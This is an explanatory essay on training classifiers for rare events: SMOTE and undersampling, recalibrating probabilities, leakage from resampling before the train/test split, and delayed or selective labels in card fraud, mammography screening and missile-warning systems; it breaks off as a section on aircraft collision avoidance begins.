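Weighting each fraud by w multiplies the predicted odds of fraud by w and leaves the order of the cases unchanged. A weighted score above 50% therefore corresponds to a real probability above 1/(1 + w), or 0.17% when w is 578. Training on 578 copies of each fraud has the same effect as a weight of 578, because the penalty for that fraud is added 578 times. With unlimited data, an ideal learner would gain nothing from weighting or duplication that it could not get from a lower threshold.

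When data are limited, the remedies differ in practice. Undersampling greatly reduces the computation needed for training (984 purchases instead of 284,807) but discards most of the information about honest customers. Duplicating positives can make a model memorise them. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) demonstrated this on mammography data with 260 positives and 10,923 negatives, using decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Copying the positives many times made the trees far larger, because the program kept adding questions to isolate each copied point. Those trees also recognised positives less well than trees trained with the paper's proposed method.

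### How SMOTE invents positives

That method, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, places new positives between existing ones:

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i)

Here x_i and x_j are real positives, each a list of feature values, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The procedure has four steps.

1. Take a real positive, x_i.
2. Find its nearest neighbours among the other positives, usually five, and pick one of them at random as x_j.
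3. Draw λ, multiply the difference between x_j and x_i by it, and add the result to x_i.
4. Label the new point positive, and repeat until there are enough.

Suppose a launch detector uses two features, how long the engine burns and how fast the missile is moving when the engine stops. One recorded missile burned for 60 seconds and reached 2 km/s. Its neighbour burned for 100 seconds and reached 3 km/s. If λ is 0.25, the artificial missile burns for 60 + 0.25 × (100 − 60) = 70 seconds and reaches 2 + 0.25 × (3 − 2) = 2.25 km/s. It lies a quarter of the way along the straight line between the two real ones, but the calculation does not take into account whether such a missile could be built.

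The original paper's text describes a point on the line, but its pseudo-code draws a new λ for every feature. If λ were 0.25 for burn time and 0.75 for speed, the synthetic missile would have a burn time of 70 seconds and a speed of 2.75 km/s, which is off the line and less like either real missile.

Generative oversamplers create synthetic positives with a learned model instead of interpolating along straight lines as SMOTE does. An engineer trains a neural network on the real positives until it produces similar ones, then generates as many as needed. Some of these networks gradually turn random noise into a realistic example, and others are language models that write table rows as text. They can follow curved patterns that SMOTE would cut across, but they need enough real positives to learn those patterns.

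### What the comparisons found

SMOTE is very popular. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) counted 34,416 works that cite it. The paper also examined 69 studies that each proposed a new method for imbalanced data, most of them variants of SMOTE or other resampling schemes. In 68 of the 69, the researchers concluded that their own method was the best. Such results are weak evidence of which method to use, particularly because about half of the audited studies chose settings using their evaluation data.

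Their own benchmark, which is more informative, compared SMOTE with no resampling across many pairings of a data set and a learning method. The winner depended on the measure. SMOTE won 83.5% of the pairings on G-mean, which depends on the threshold for flagging a case and is the square root of the product of recall and the share of negatives left unflagged. It won 49.7% on AUROC, which measures only how well a model ranks cases, and 34.3% on the area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to false alarms among the highest scores.

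They then trained random forests and gradient boosting, two strong methods that combine many decision trees, on the original data and chose the threshold using the training set. This gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE, by a median of about 0.04 with both methods. Class weights did no better or worse than SMOTE. So most of SMOTE's apparent benefit with strong learners comes from the effect of a lower threshold, which can be set without synthetic examples.

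SMOTE hurt the newest kind of model in the benchmark, a tabular foundation model called TabPFN-3.5. Its makers trained it in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. Given a new table with some labelled rows, it predicts the missing labels in a single pass. On 38 tasks, adding SMOTE lowered its AUROC by a median of 0.017 and its area under the precision–recall curve by 0.032. Without SMOTE, it ranked cases better than random forests or gradient boosting. This result comes from one model in one configuration, but it suggests that oversampling matters less as models improve.

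There is less evidence on generative oversamplers. Intharah and colleagues found 561 papers that propose one, 418 of them since 2023, but hardly any independent tests. The one comparison they describe, by Sakho and colleagues, covered ten rebalancing strategies, including deep generative models. Leaving the data unchanged was competitive on most of the 13 data sets.

Hospitals provide the best test on real decisions. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) collected ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, in which 1.9% to 34.9% of cases were positive. They asked the developers of several published risk models to retrain them on the original data and on versions balanced 1:1 by duplication, undersampling and SMOTE, changing nothing else. The test data kept their natural balance.

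None of the three methods improved discrimination overall. The typical change in AUROC was −0.002 for duplication, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. Calibration became clearly worse. Andersen and colleagues measured it partly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for no event). Lower scores are better. The table gives AUROC followed by the Brier score for four of their models.

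| Prediction task and model | Original data | Duplication | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undiagnosed diabetes, gradient boosting | 0.83 / 0.027 | 0.83 / 0.162 | 0.83 / 0.184 | 0.82 / 0.043 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 0.76 / 0.089 | 0.76 / 0.201 | 0.75 / 0.212 | 0.76 / 0.198 |
| Raised ketones in diabetes, TabPFN | 0.78 / 0.140 | 0.75 / 0.171 | 0.78 / 0.193 | 0.77 / 0.158 |
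| Low blood sugar in intensive care, random forest | 0.88 / 0.016 | 0.86 / 0.017 | 0.91 / 0.118 | 0.88 / 0.020 |

In the diabetes data, 4% of people were positive, so assigning everyone a 4% risk would give a Brier score of 0.038. The models trained on duplicated or undersampled data had worse Brier scores than this, although they ranked people as well as before resampling.

Resampling clearly improved ranking only for the random forest in the last row. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 but made its Brier score much worse. Duplication hardly changed its probabilities, probably because each final branch of a fully grown tree contains a single class, so copying the cases in it doesn't change its score. Resampling therefore distorts the scores of some learners more than others.

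Andersen and colleagues tested only full 1:1 balancing and did not correct the probabilities afterwards. Milder balancing might do less damage, and correcting the probabilities can repair some of the damage.

### Why Kovács found a benefit

The largest independent benchmark had the opposite result. In 2019 György Kovács tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 imbalanced data sets. According to Intharah and colleagues, he found that SMOTE improved every learner on every measure. Average AUROC rose from 0.857 to 0.900 with a support vector machine, which fits the boundary that best separates two classes, and from 0.812 to 0.881 with a decision tree.

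The choice of learners probably explains this result. A shifted threshold cannot explain it, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. Kovács used a single decision tree, a support vector machine, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network. A single tree gives the same score to every case in a branch, so it ranks cases crudely when there are few positives, and adding positives makes it draw finer distinctions. A random forest already draws finer distinctions by averaging hundreds of trees. Intharah and colleagues report that Elor and Averbuch-Elor reached a similar conclusion in 2022, finding that balancing helped weak learners but did not improve the predictions of strong ones.

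Kovács also left class weights and tuned thresholds out of the comparison. Without class weights, we can't tell whether the gain came from the synthetic points or from giving positives more influence. The best of the 85 methods beat plain SMOTE by less than 0.01 in AUROC, so the choice of variant hardly mattered. An engineer who has to use a simple model, perhaps because it must run on old hardware, still has a reason to try oversampling.

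### Turning scores back into probabilities

Undersampling distorts probabilities in a known way, so an engineer can reverse it. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, derived the correction, and counting cases leads to the same formula. Take a group of similar cases with P positives and Q negatives, so that the real probability is p = P/(P + Q). Undersampling keeps all the positives and a share β of the negatives. A model trained on what remains learns the score

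s = P / (P + βQ) = p / (p + β(1 − p))

Multiplying out gives sp + βs(1 − p) = p. Collecting the terms in p gives βs = p(βs + 1 − s), and so

p = βs / (βs + 1 − s)

Balancing the card-fraud data 1:1 keeps 492 of 284,315 honest purchases, so β is about 0.0017. A score of 95% then becomes

0.0017 × 0.95 / (0.0017 × 0.95 + 0.05) ≈ 3%

A purchase with a score that suggests almost certain fraud can be 97% likely to be honest. A score of 99% corresponds to about a 15% probability of fraud, and that probability does not pass 50% until the score is above 99.8%. A bank that applied its cost-based threshold to the raw scores would therefore block far too many honest purchases. *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection by using Calibrated Probabilities* tests two ways of calibrating fraud scores for such decisions.

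The correction never changes the order of the cases, but undersampling can, through two opposing effects. It spreads out the low scores, which makes similar cases easier to tell apart, but leaves fewer examples, which makes every score noisier. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues showed that ranking improves only where the spreading outweighs the extra noise, mostly among cases with a low probability. In one simulation with 5% positives, about 89% of the test points met this condition. For those points, full balancing raised the rank correlation between the scores and the true probabilities from 0.30 to 0.75. But the condition depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance for real data, so an engineer has to test whether undersampling helps.

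The derivation assumes that the engineer discards negatives at random and leaves the positives unchanged. SMOTE breaks the second assumption, because its artificial positives do not have the same distribution as real ones. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that recalibration repairs scores after SMOTE but the formula does not. Recalibration fits a curve from scores to observed outcomes, using cases that the model has not trained on and that have the natural base rate. Across five data sets, it cut the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.061 to 0.021. *Using Platt’s Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* examines the limits of the usual curve, Platt scaling, after undersampling.

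Liu's most extreme data set had only 34 positives among 2,417 cases. Undersampling left about 50 training examples and raised the average gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes the increase to the small sample, because another balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. But both samples were artificially balanced, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of sample size from the effect of balancing. A model that has learned little from balanced data gives every case a score near 50%, and with a real base rate of 1.4% that alone would produce a gap of almost 0.5. The formula might have corrected much of this error.

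Both corrections depend on the real base rate. An engineer who does not know β needs the base rate to apply the formula, and recalibration requires a sample of cases, including positives, in their natural proportions.

### Oversampling before the split

Oversampling has also produced many false successes. Engineers train a classifier on one part of the data and test it on the rest. If they run SMOTE before splitting the data, the training set may contain artificial positives made from real positives in the test set, and closely resembling them. This leakage of information from the test data into the training data can inflate the classifier's test score.

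Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, showed how much running SMOTE before splitting the data into training and test sets can inflate AUROC. They generated 10,000 points with five random features and labelled a random 10% of them positive. No classifier can predict random labels, so AUROC should be about 0.5. It was 0.48 when they split the data first, but 0.95 when they ran SMOTE first.

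A public database holds 300 recordings of electrical activity in the womb, 38 of them from pregnancies that ended in premature birth. Many researchers had reported near-perfect predictions of premature birth from it. Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt 11 of these studies and could match the published figures only by oversampling before splitting the data into training and test sets. Seven of the studies had reported AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.99. When the data were split first, the same methods gave AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.62. Oversampling helped a little when applied correctly, but the results without it were close to guessing.

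Fraud research has the same problem. To demonstrate it, Hayat and Magnier (2025), in *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, deliberately made the mistake of running SMOTE on all the card-fraud data before splitting it, then trained a very simple neural network. With no hidden layer, the network had a recall of 94% and a precision of 97.6%. With a hidden layer of 16 neurons, recall reached 99.9% and precision 99.2%, better than many of the sophisticated systems in the literature.

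These numbers look so good partly because of leakage and partly because half of the test set was now fraud. They imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% for the larger network. If recall and false-alarm rates stayed the same at the real base rate of 0.17%, precision would be about 18% for the larger network and under 7% for the simplest. Hayat and Magnier did not report results for the same model with the steps in the right order, so their experiment does not show how much of the 99.9% recall comes from leakage.

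*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) made that comparison on 7,043 customer records from a fictional telephone company, labelled by whether the customer left. It measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Across ten kinds of classifier, F1 averaged 0.58 with SMOTE after the split and 0.84 with SMOTE before it. Class weights gave 0.57 in either order, because they add no new rows that could carry information from the test set into training. Roy found that SMOTE before the split had built about 36% of the artificial training points from customers in the test set. Applying SMOTE first also balances the test set, which again explains part of the increase. By a rough calculation from Roy's averages, balance alone would raise F1 from 0.58 to about 0.68, and leakage accounts for the rest.

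Resampling before splitting the data is a common error. Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample of papers that apply resampling to a practical problem and obtained the full text of 110. In 46, the researchers had made this error, in 41 they had resampled correctly, and in 23 they did not say. After weighting by year, an estimated 37% of applications contain the error, with a 95% interval from 26% to 48%. The rate shows no clear trend over time. None of the 110 papers reported results from a system in use, which would have revealed the error.

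### Variants of one simulated attack

A developer who works with simulated attacks can make the same mistake without using SMOTE. For example, a team might write 50 attack scenarios, run each one 1,000 times with small changes to launch times, weather and sensor noise, then shuffle the 50,000 runs and set aside a fifth of them for testing. Almost every test run would then have about 800 near-duplicates in the training set. A classifier could score close to 100% by memorising the 50 scenarios, and the test would not measure how well it handles a new one.

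Vandewiele and colleagues found a similar problem in the premature-birth research, where some teams had cut each recording into segments. Vandewiele and colleagues warn that segments of one woman's recording must not appear in both the training and test sets. For simulated attacks, the equivalent is to hold out whole scenarios, training the classifier on 40 and testing it on the other 10. Ideally, a different team writes those 10 with a different simulator, since scenarios by the same author may share unstated assumptions.

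The 10,000 shuffled test runs come from only 10 new scenarios, and the scenarios are the independent trials. Detecting every run is therefore compatible with missing up to 26% of such scenarios. If all the runs were independent, the same result would limit the miss rate to 0.03%, by the rule of three. Running each scenario another thousand times would not lower the 26% figure, which also covers only the kinds of attack that the scenario writers thought of.

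### Launch detection

For launch detection, the simplest remedies also have the strongest support. Engineers have an archive of both real launches and false tracks, so they can train a strong learner on the original data, try class weights, and set the threshold on held-out launches. A filter for false tracks like the one the Space Force tested needs very high recall, which a low threshold provides directly. Engineers can use SMOTE or a generative model if it then does better on the held-out launches, but the evidence gives little reason to start with either.

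Undersampling is practical because thousands of false tracks accumulate every month, but it can discard rare and important examples. A rare kind of reflection or gas flare might appear ten times in the archive, and keeping one track in a hundred would probably remove all ten. The detector would then have had no training on it when it appeared in service. Keeping all the unusual negatives and thinning out only the common ones avoids this, but the simple correction no longer applies, and the engineers would have to recalibrate the detector.

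Engineers must correct the scores if officers will read them as probabilities. If one in 1,200 potential events is a real missile, a score of 90% from a detector trained on balanced data means a probability of about 0.7%. The base rate may be many times higher in a war with daily missile fire than in a quiet month, so a correction based on the quiet month would make every wartime score too low. Engineers can use the archive to update the base rate.

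A random split of the archive would put near-copies in both the training and test sets, because several satellites may record the same launch and one test range may fire the same type of missile every few months. Holding out entire launches keeps recordings of the same launch out of both sets at once, and holding out entire missile types shows how well the detector performs on a type it has not seen.

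SMOTE is least useful for those new missiles. It needs at least two real positives, and with two it can only add points on the line between them. No feature can go beyond the recorded range. If the recorded missiles burned for 60 to 100 seconds, SMOTE will never produce one that burns for 150. It can also produce nonsense. Two missiles on compass headings of 350° and 10° both flew almost due north, but the point halfway between them has a heading of 180°, due south. A physical simulation of a missile's flight avoids such errors and can go beyond the recorded range, so it is the better source of extra launches.

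### Attack detection

These remedies don't work for attack detection because there are no positive examples. A class weight multiplies the penalty for errors on positives, which is zero at any weight when there are no positives. Oversampling requires examples to copy or interpolate between, and a generative model requires examples to train on. Lowering the threshold of a classifier trained only on negatives just flags the harmless tracks that happen to score highest.

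Simulated attacks could supply the missing positive examples, but the designers would then choose the balance between the classes, and the scores depend on that choice. Converting a score into a probability requires the real base rate, which nobody knows. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of simulated attacks and recorded negatives gives an event a score of 99%. If one in 100,000 of the events it assesses is an attack, the corrected probability is 0.1%. If the rate is one in 1,000, the probability is 9%, and if it is one in 10, as somebody might argue in a severe crisis, the probability is 92%. Recalibration cannot solve this problem, because it requires data from real attacks.

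The designers could leave the base rate out. When the training data are balanced 1:1, the odds form of the score is a likelihood ratio, so a score of 99% means that the sensor pattern is 99 times as common among the simulated attacks as among the recorded negatives. Displaying "99 times" and naming the simulations behind it would be a weaker claim than displaying "99%", and officers could combine the ratio with their own judgement of how likely an attack was beforehand. The ratio would still depend on simulated attacks looking like real ones. SMOTE also adds invented positives, but Liu could at least repair the scores afterwards with real positives that the model had not seen.

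## How each field learns whether an alarm was right

Engineers need cases with independently established outcomes to recalibrate a detector or measure its recall. This ground truth usually becomes available only after the system has made its decision, a delay called verification latency. The delay is days or weeks in card fraud and up to several years in cancer screening. It would be short for a nuclear attack, because an intercontinental missile lands about half an hour after launch, but a leader might have to act before the attack is confirmed.

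### Quick and slow labels in card fraud

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2018) describes how labels reach a working fraud-detection system, using a payment company's system as its model. Fixed rules reject the most obvious frauds immediately, and a classifier scores the payments that get through. Investigators phone the cardholders behind the riskiest payments and record each payment as genuine or fraudulent. When they confirm a fraud, they block the card and check its other recent payments. They have time to check only a small number of cards, which the paper's tests set at 100 a day.

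For all other payments, the company has to wait to see whether the customer notices a fraud on their statement and disputes it. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the company counts it as genuine. A fraud that both the classifier and the customer missed is therefore labelled genuine in the training data and does not lower the measured recall.

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) measured how long investigators in a real system took to block compromised cards after the first fraud. Investigators had blocked only 1% of the cards within an hour and 30% within a day, and they took a week to ten days to block a large majority.

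One advantage of waiting is that later payments help to explain earlier ones. If several more purchases in the same foreign city follow a suspicious one, for example, the customer is probably travelling. More than 90% of the accounts had another payment within a day of the first fraud. Nguyen and colleagues gave a neural network the payments before and after the one in question, and it detected fraud better than a network that had only the earlier payments.

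Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how best to combine the investigators' quick labels with the slow ones. They used more than 54 million online payments from 2014 and 2015 and a seven-day delay. In the table, precision covers only the payments ranked riskiest each day, while AUROC covers all payments.

| Labels used for training | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Slow labels only | 57% | 0.94 |
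| Quick and slow labels mixed | 61% | 0.91 |
| Every label at once (impossible in practice) | 63% | 0.96 |
| Investigators' quick labels only | 73% | 0.87 |
| One classifier for each kind of label, scores averaged | 77% | 0.94 |

Having every label immediately raised precision from 57% to 63%. Both classifiers trained on about a week of payments, so most of the difference comes from using labels that are a week old.

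The investigators' labels gave even higher precision, despite being far fewer. They come from suspicious cards, so a classifier trained on them learns to tell frauds from genuine payments that resemble frauds, but it is much worse at ranking ordinary payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried to correct for this unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of payment investigators seldom check. Precision fell from 73% to 68% because the correction reduced the weight of the payments most likely to be fraudulent. The same correction worked when they selected payments by amount instead of by suspicion.

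### Blocked payments and rejected loans

A bank that blocks a payment automatically may never find out whether it was fraudulent. No money has moved, so nobody disputes the charge. An honest customer might complain or just use another card. Statisticians call labels selective when, as here, the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made small loans. The company had repayment records only for loans its officers had approved. If an AI system would have refused one of those loans, the records showed whether the borrower had defaulted. If it would have approved an applicant the officers had turned down, there was no repayment record because no loan had been made.

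If a bank blocked 1,000 payments last month and a new model would have let 200 of them through, anywhere from none to all of those 200 may have been frauds. More records of the same kind would not narrow that range. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that narrows it by randomly assigning cases to two decision processes run by people. Each process approves some cases that the other would have refused, but the outcomes of cases that both would refuse remain unknown.

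Checking payments at random would give representative labels but find few frauds. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) uses data in which about 0.2% of payments were frauds. At that rate, 100 random checks a day would find one fraud every five days, while 100 targeted checks with 77% precision would find 77 a day. Carcillo and colleagues conclude that choosing all checks at random would be impractical for a real fraud team.

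### Deng's test for automation

A bank can still check a small random share of payments. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, uses such audits to decide which payments a bank may handle without an analyst. The bank would automatically approve low-scoring payments and block high-scoring ones, and send the rest to analysts. Deng's method permits each kind of automation only if the audit results received so far support a low enough error rate. Otherwise the payments stay with the analysts.

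Deng proves that past labels alone can never justify automation. When a bank decides which payments to approve automatically today, its record includes all scores and audit results so far, but not the labels for today's payments. That record could be identical whether every payment the bank approves automatically today is honest or every one is a fraud. The bank would make the same decision in both cases, so no rule based on the record can guarantee a fraud rate below 100% among those payments. The bank can exclude the bad case only by assuming something about how fast the risk can change.

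Deng writes this assumption into the test. The bank may automate a group of payments if

upper bound on the audited error rate + L × average age of the audits ≤ risk limit

where L is the fastest rise in risk that the bank is prepared to assume. Old audits count for less because the risk has had more time to rise since then.

On the first test day of a data set of online purchases, 6,643 audits had come back, with an average age of 15 days. They contained 85 frauds, or 1.3%. Allowing for chance, the upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, just below the limit of 2%. Assuming no daily rise in risk (L = 0), the bank could approve 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments automatically. Analysts still had to decide the other 490 and audit 308 of the approved ones. Frauds later turned out to make up 1.48% of the approved payments, which was within the limit. But if the bank had allowed for a rise in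 risk of just 0.01 percentage points a day, the age of the audits would have added 0.15 points to the upper bound, putting it over the limit, and the bank would have needed a stricter score cut-off.

The next table shows how much of the work Deng's method automated on three data sets, depending on the rise in risk that the bank assumes.

| Assumed rise per period, as a share of the risk limit | Online purchases | Two-day card data | Bitcoin transactions |
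|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A period is a day for the online purchases, an hour for the card data and a longer time step for Bitcoin. The risk limits also differ, so the columns can't be used to rank the data sets. In all three, the high automation rates in the top row depend on assuming that risk does not rise at all before the labels arrive.

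There were too few past audits for the bank to estimate how much the risk could change from one period to the next. The early part of each data set was compatible with jumps of about 8 to 16 times the risk limit. Underestimating the change is dangerous. Deng simulated groups of payments whose risk was 5% above the limit, and the method wrongly approved them in at most 4% of runs with the right allowance for change, but in up to 99.96% with no allowance.

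Audits also take up analysts' time. For the online purchases, auditing 5% of payments left analysts with 27% of all payments to handle, because the evidence was too weak to automate more of the decisions. Auditing 10% reduced the share to 23%, and auditing 30% raised it to 38%. These figures come from simulated audits and delays, since the public data sets contain neither. Evidence for automatic blocking was much harder to obtain than for automatic approval, and only the Bitcoin data ever had enough to allow blocking.

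### Cancers that appear after a clear mammogram

In breast screening, radiologists call a woman back if her mammogram looks suspicious, and further imaging or a biopsy settles whether she has cancer. Nobody takes random biopsies from women with clear mammograms, so screening programmes learn about misses mainly from interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. A tumour that causes a lump eight months after a clear mammogram was probably already there at the screening, and the radiologists may have overlooked it.

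*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) used interval cancers to measure misses in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The table's interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and its detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

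| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The gain in recall was statistically significant, but the 12% fall in interval cancers was not. The 95% confidence interval for that change runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly succeeded. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 per 1,000 women, or one fewer interval cancer for about every 4,800 women screened.

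Recall rose more clearly than misses fell because of how the trial had to calculate recall. It divided the cancers found at screening by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5% with AI. If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections alone would have raised recall from 74% to 78%, so they account for about two-thirds of the improvement. The extra detections benefit women only if those cancers would otherwise have harmed them. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's experts think most would have, because they were mostly small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

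The number of interval cancers is an imperfect count of misses. It includes some tumours that started or became visible only after the screening. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer and sort them into real misses, those with minimal signs and those correctly read as clear. The count can also leave out a slow-growing tumour that radiologists miss, because it may stay hidden until the next screening.

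Measured recall therefore depends on how long researchers wait. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* followed British women for 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round. Google's AI had a recall of 54%, compared with 44% for the first radiologist who read each mammogram. The longer follow-up probably explains much of the gap between these figures and the Swedish ones, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

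Waiting longer gives a more accurate count of misses, but the result is more out of date. The Swedish trial enrolled its last women in December 2022 and completed follow-up by December 2025. A hospital choosing software in 2026 can consult the trial's recall figure, but that figure is for software from 2021 and 2022.

### Shadow operation

Engineers can learn something about a new system before the labels arrive by running it on live data while nobody acts on its output, which is called shadow operation. Google's mammography AI ran this way at 12 sites on 9,266 cases. The researchers learned, without putting any patient at risk, that the threshold needed recalibrating because the new cases differed from the earlier data.

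This kind of change is visible in the inputs or the scores. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested what such monitoring can detect, using about 590,000 online payments and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days for the labels. The monitoring detected every artificial change in what the payments looked like, but it detected nothing when the payments looked the same and different ones were fraudulent. Only new labels can reveal that second kind of change, which fraudsters try to cause by imitating honest customers.

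Shadow operation also does not solve the problem of selective labels. The existing system still makes the decisions, so a bank cannot check whether a shadow model was right about a payment that the existing system blocked.

### Labels for launch detection

Operators of launch detection systems get most of their labels within a missile's flight time. A real missile keeps climbing, appears on radar and lands, whereas sunlight reflected from a cloud fades. Operators can later compare their tracks with announced tests, space launches and reports from war zones. Every quiet day also adds more than 200 negative examples.

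Misses are harder to find. If a filter hides the tracks it rejects, nobody examines them, and a real launch among them stays labeled as a false track in the archive, much as an undisputed fraud stays recorded as an honest payment at a bank. Engineers who retrained the filter on that archive would teach it to reject similar launches. They can avoid this by showing operators the doubtful tracks.

Random audits of rejected tracks would help less than they do in banking. The Space Force's filter would reject about 62,000 tracks a year. Suppose it wrongly rejected two real launches a year, which is about the most that its test results allow. Analysts who re-examined a random tenth of the rejected tracks would study more than 6,000 a year and find a real launch about once every five years. It would be more efficient to list launches known from other sources and check whether the filter kept them.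 The list would work like a register of interval cancers. It would contain too many large, publicised launches and too few small rockets fired under cloud, so recall measured from it would probably be too high.

Deng's reasoning also shows how far back the engineers should look. Suppose a filter has lost none of the five real launches in each of the past W months. Suppose too that its loss rate could rise by up to 0.1 percentage points a month as missiles and sensors change. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its past loss rate is 3/(5W), or 60/W per cent. The launches are W/2 months old on average, so the bound on today's loss rate, in per cent, is

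60/W + 0.1 × W/2

The bound is 5.6% with one year of records, falls to a minimum of 3.5% with about three years, and rises to 6.5% with ten. Adding records from beyond the third year weakens the guarantee. To get a bound below 3.5%, the engineers would need records of more launches per month, perhaps from allies' sensors, or good reason to assume slower change.

Shadow operation suits launch detection well. A new filter can run beside the old one for a year, and engineers can then compare both filters' detections with the launches that occurred. Because real launches keep occurring, they can measure recall as well as the false-alarm rate.

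### Labels for attack detection

A warning centre can also learn quickly whether an attack alarm was right, as long as nobody acts on it. If software reports a missile attack and no warhead has landed an hour later, the alarm was false. The centre could therefore run an attack detector in shadow operation and count its false alarms per year. It could also replay decades of archived sensor data in a few weeks, although the archive contains few crises and much of it comes from older sensors.

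Neither method can measure recall, which is 0/0 when there are no attacks on record. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, warn that common software replaces such a result with zero by default, and they argue that engineers should report no measurement instead. They also examine using the model's own probabilities in place of labels that have not arrived. In their worked example, this produces a recall of 75% for a class with no cases in the period measured. For an attack detector, recall estimated this way would reflect only the model's confidence in its own predictions.

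Auditing the events that a detector dismissed does not solve the problem either. Experts could re-examine a random sample of these events and would find no nuclear attacks. This would put an upper bound on the share of dismissed events that were attacks, but a detector that was switched off would have passed every such audit since the first intercontinental missiles entered service, because no nuclear attack has occurred in that time.

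Waiting for a real attack is not a workable way to test a detector. If the risk of attack is 1% a year, a detector would have to run for about 300 years to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one attack. Even if it detected that attack, its recall could still be as low as 5%, at 95% confidence.

Good results in shadow operation can also become outdated without any sign in the sensor data. If a country puts nuclear warheads on a missile that has so far carried only conventional ones, the plume and flight path may stay the same while the meaning of a launch changes. Monitoring the inputs would then fail, as it did in Solozobov's test.

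A leader who retaliates before impact acts without knowing for certain whether the alarm was right. Evidence accumulates during the flight, as later payments do after a suspicious purchase, so a decision after 20 minutes can draw on more radar data than one after five. But a country that fears losing its missiles on the ground may not wait for impact to confirm the attack.

The response to a false alarm can cause the alarm to be labeled correct. Suppose a false alarm leads a president to launch missiles after 15 minutes. The adversary detects this real attack and fires back, and its nuclear warheads land about an hour after the alarm. A program that counts an alarm as correct whenever detonations follow would mislabel this one. Investigators could reconstruct the order of the launches from the sensor data, but only if they and the data survived.

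Warnings issued before any launch, by contrast, can be hard to check afterward. Suppose software predicts an attack, the government puts its forces on alert, and no attack comes. The prediction may have been wrong, or the alert may have deterred the attacker. Like a bank that has blocked a payment, the government can't see what would have happened if it hadn't acted. Unlike the bank, it can't test its predictions by ignoring a random share of warnings.

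## Aircraft collision avoidance built on modelled encounters

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) estimates that jet airliners collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours. They fly more than 75 million hours a year, so one collision happens every eight or nine years, which is far too few to train a classifier. Aviation engineers solved this problem by modelling how aircraft move in ordinary traffic and calculating which movements would bring two of them together.

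Today's airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It gives a traffic advisory when another aircraft is close, and a resolution advisory, such as "climb", when a collision looks likely. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and applies many handwritten rules, which assume that pilots respond after five seconds. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS. The rules didn't allow TCAS to reverse its advice to the other crew, and the aircraft collided. TCAS also raises many unnecessary alerts. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts occur during normal, safe procedures. Changing one rule can affect the others in ways that are hard to predict, so the US Federal Aviation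 Administration (FAA) funded a replacement, ACAS X, which chooses advisories mainly from a table of calculated costs.

### From radar records to simulated encounters

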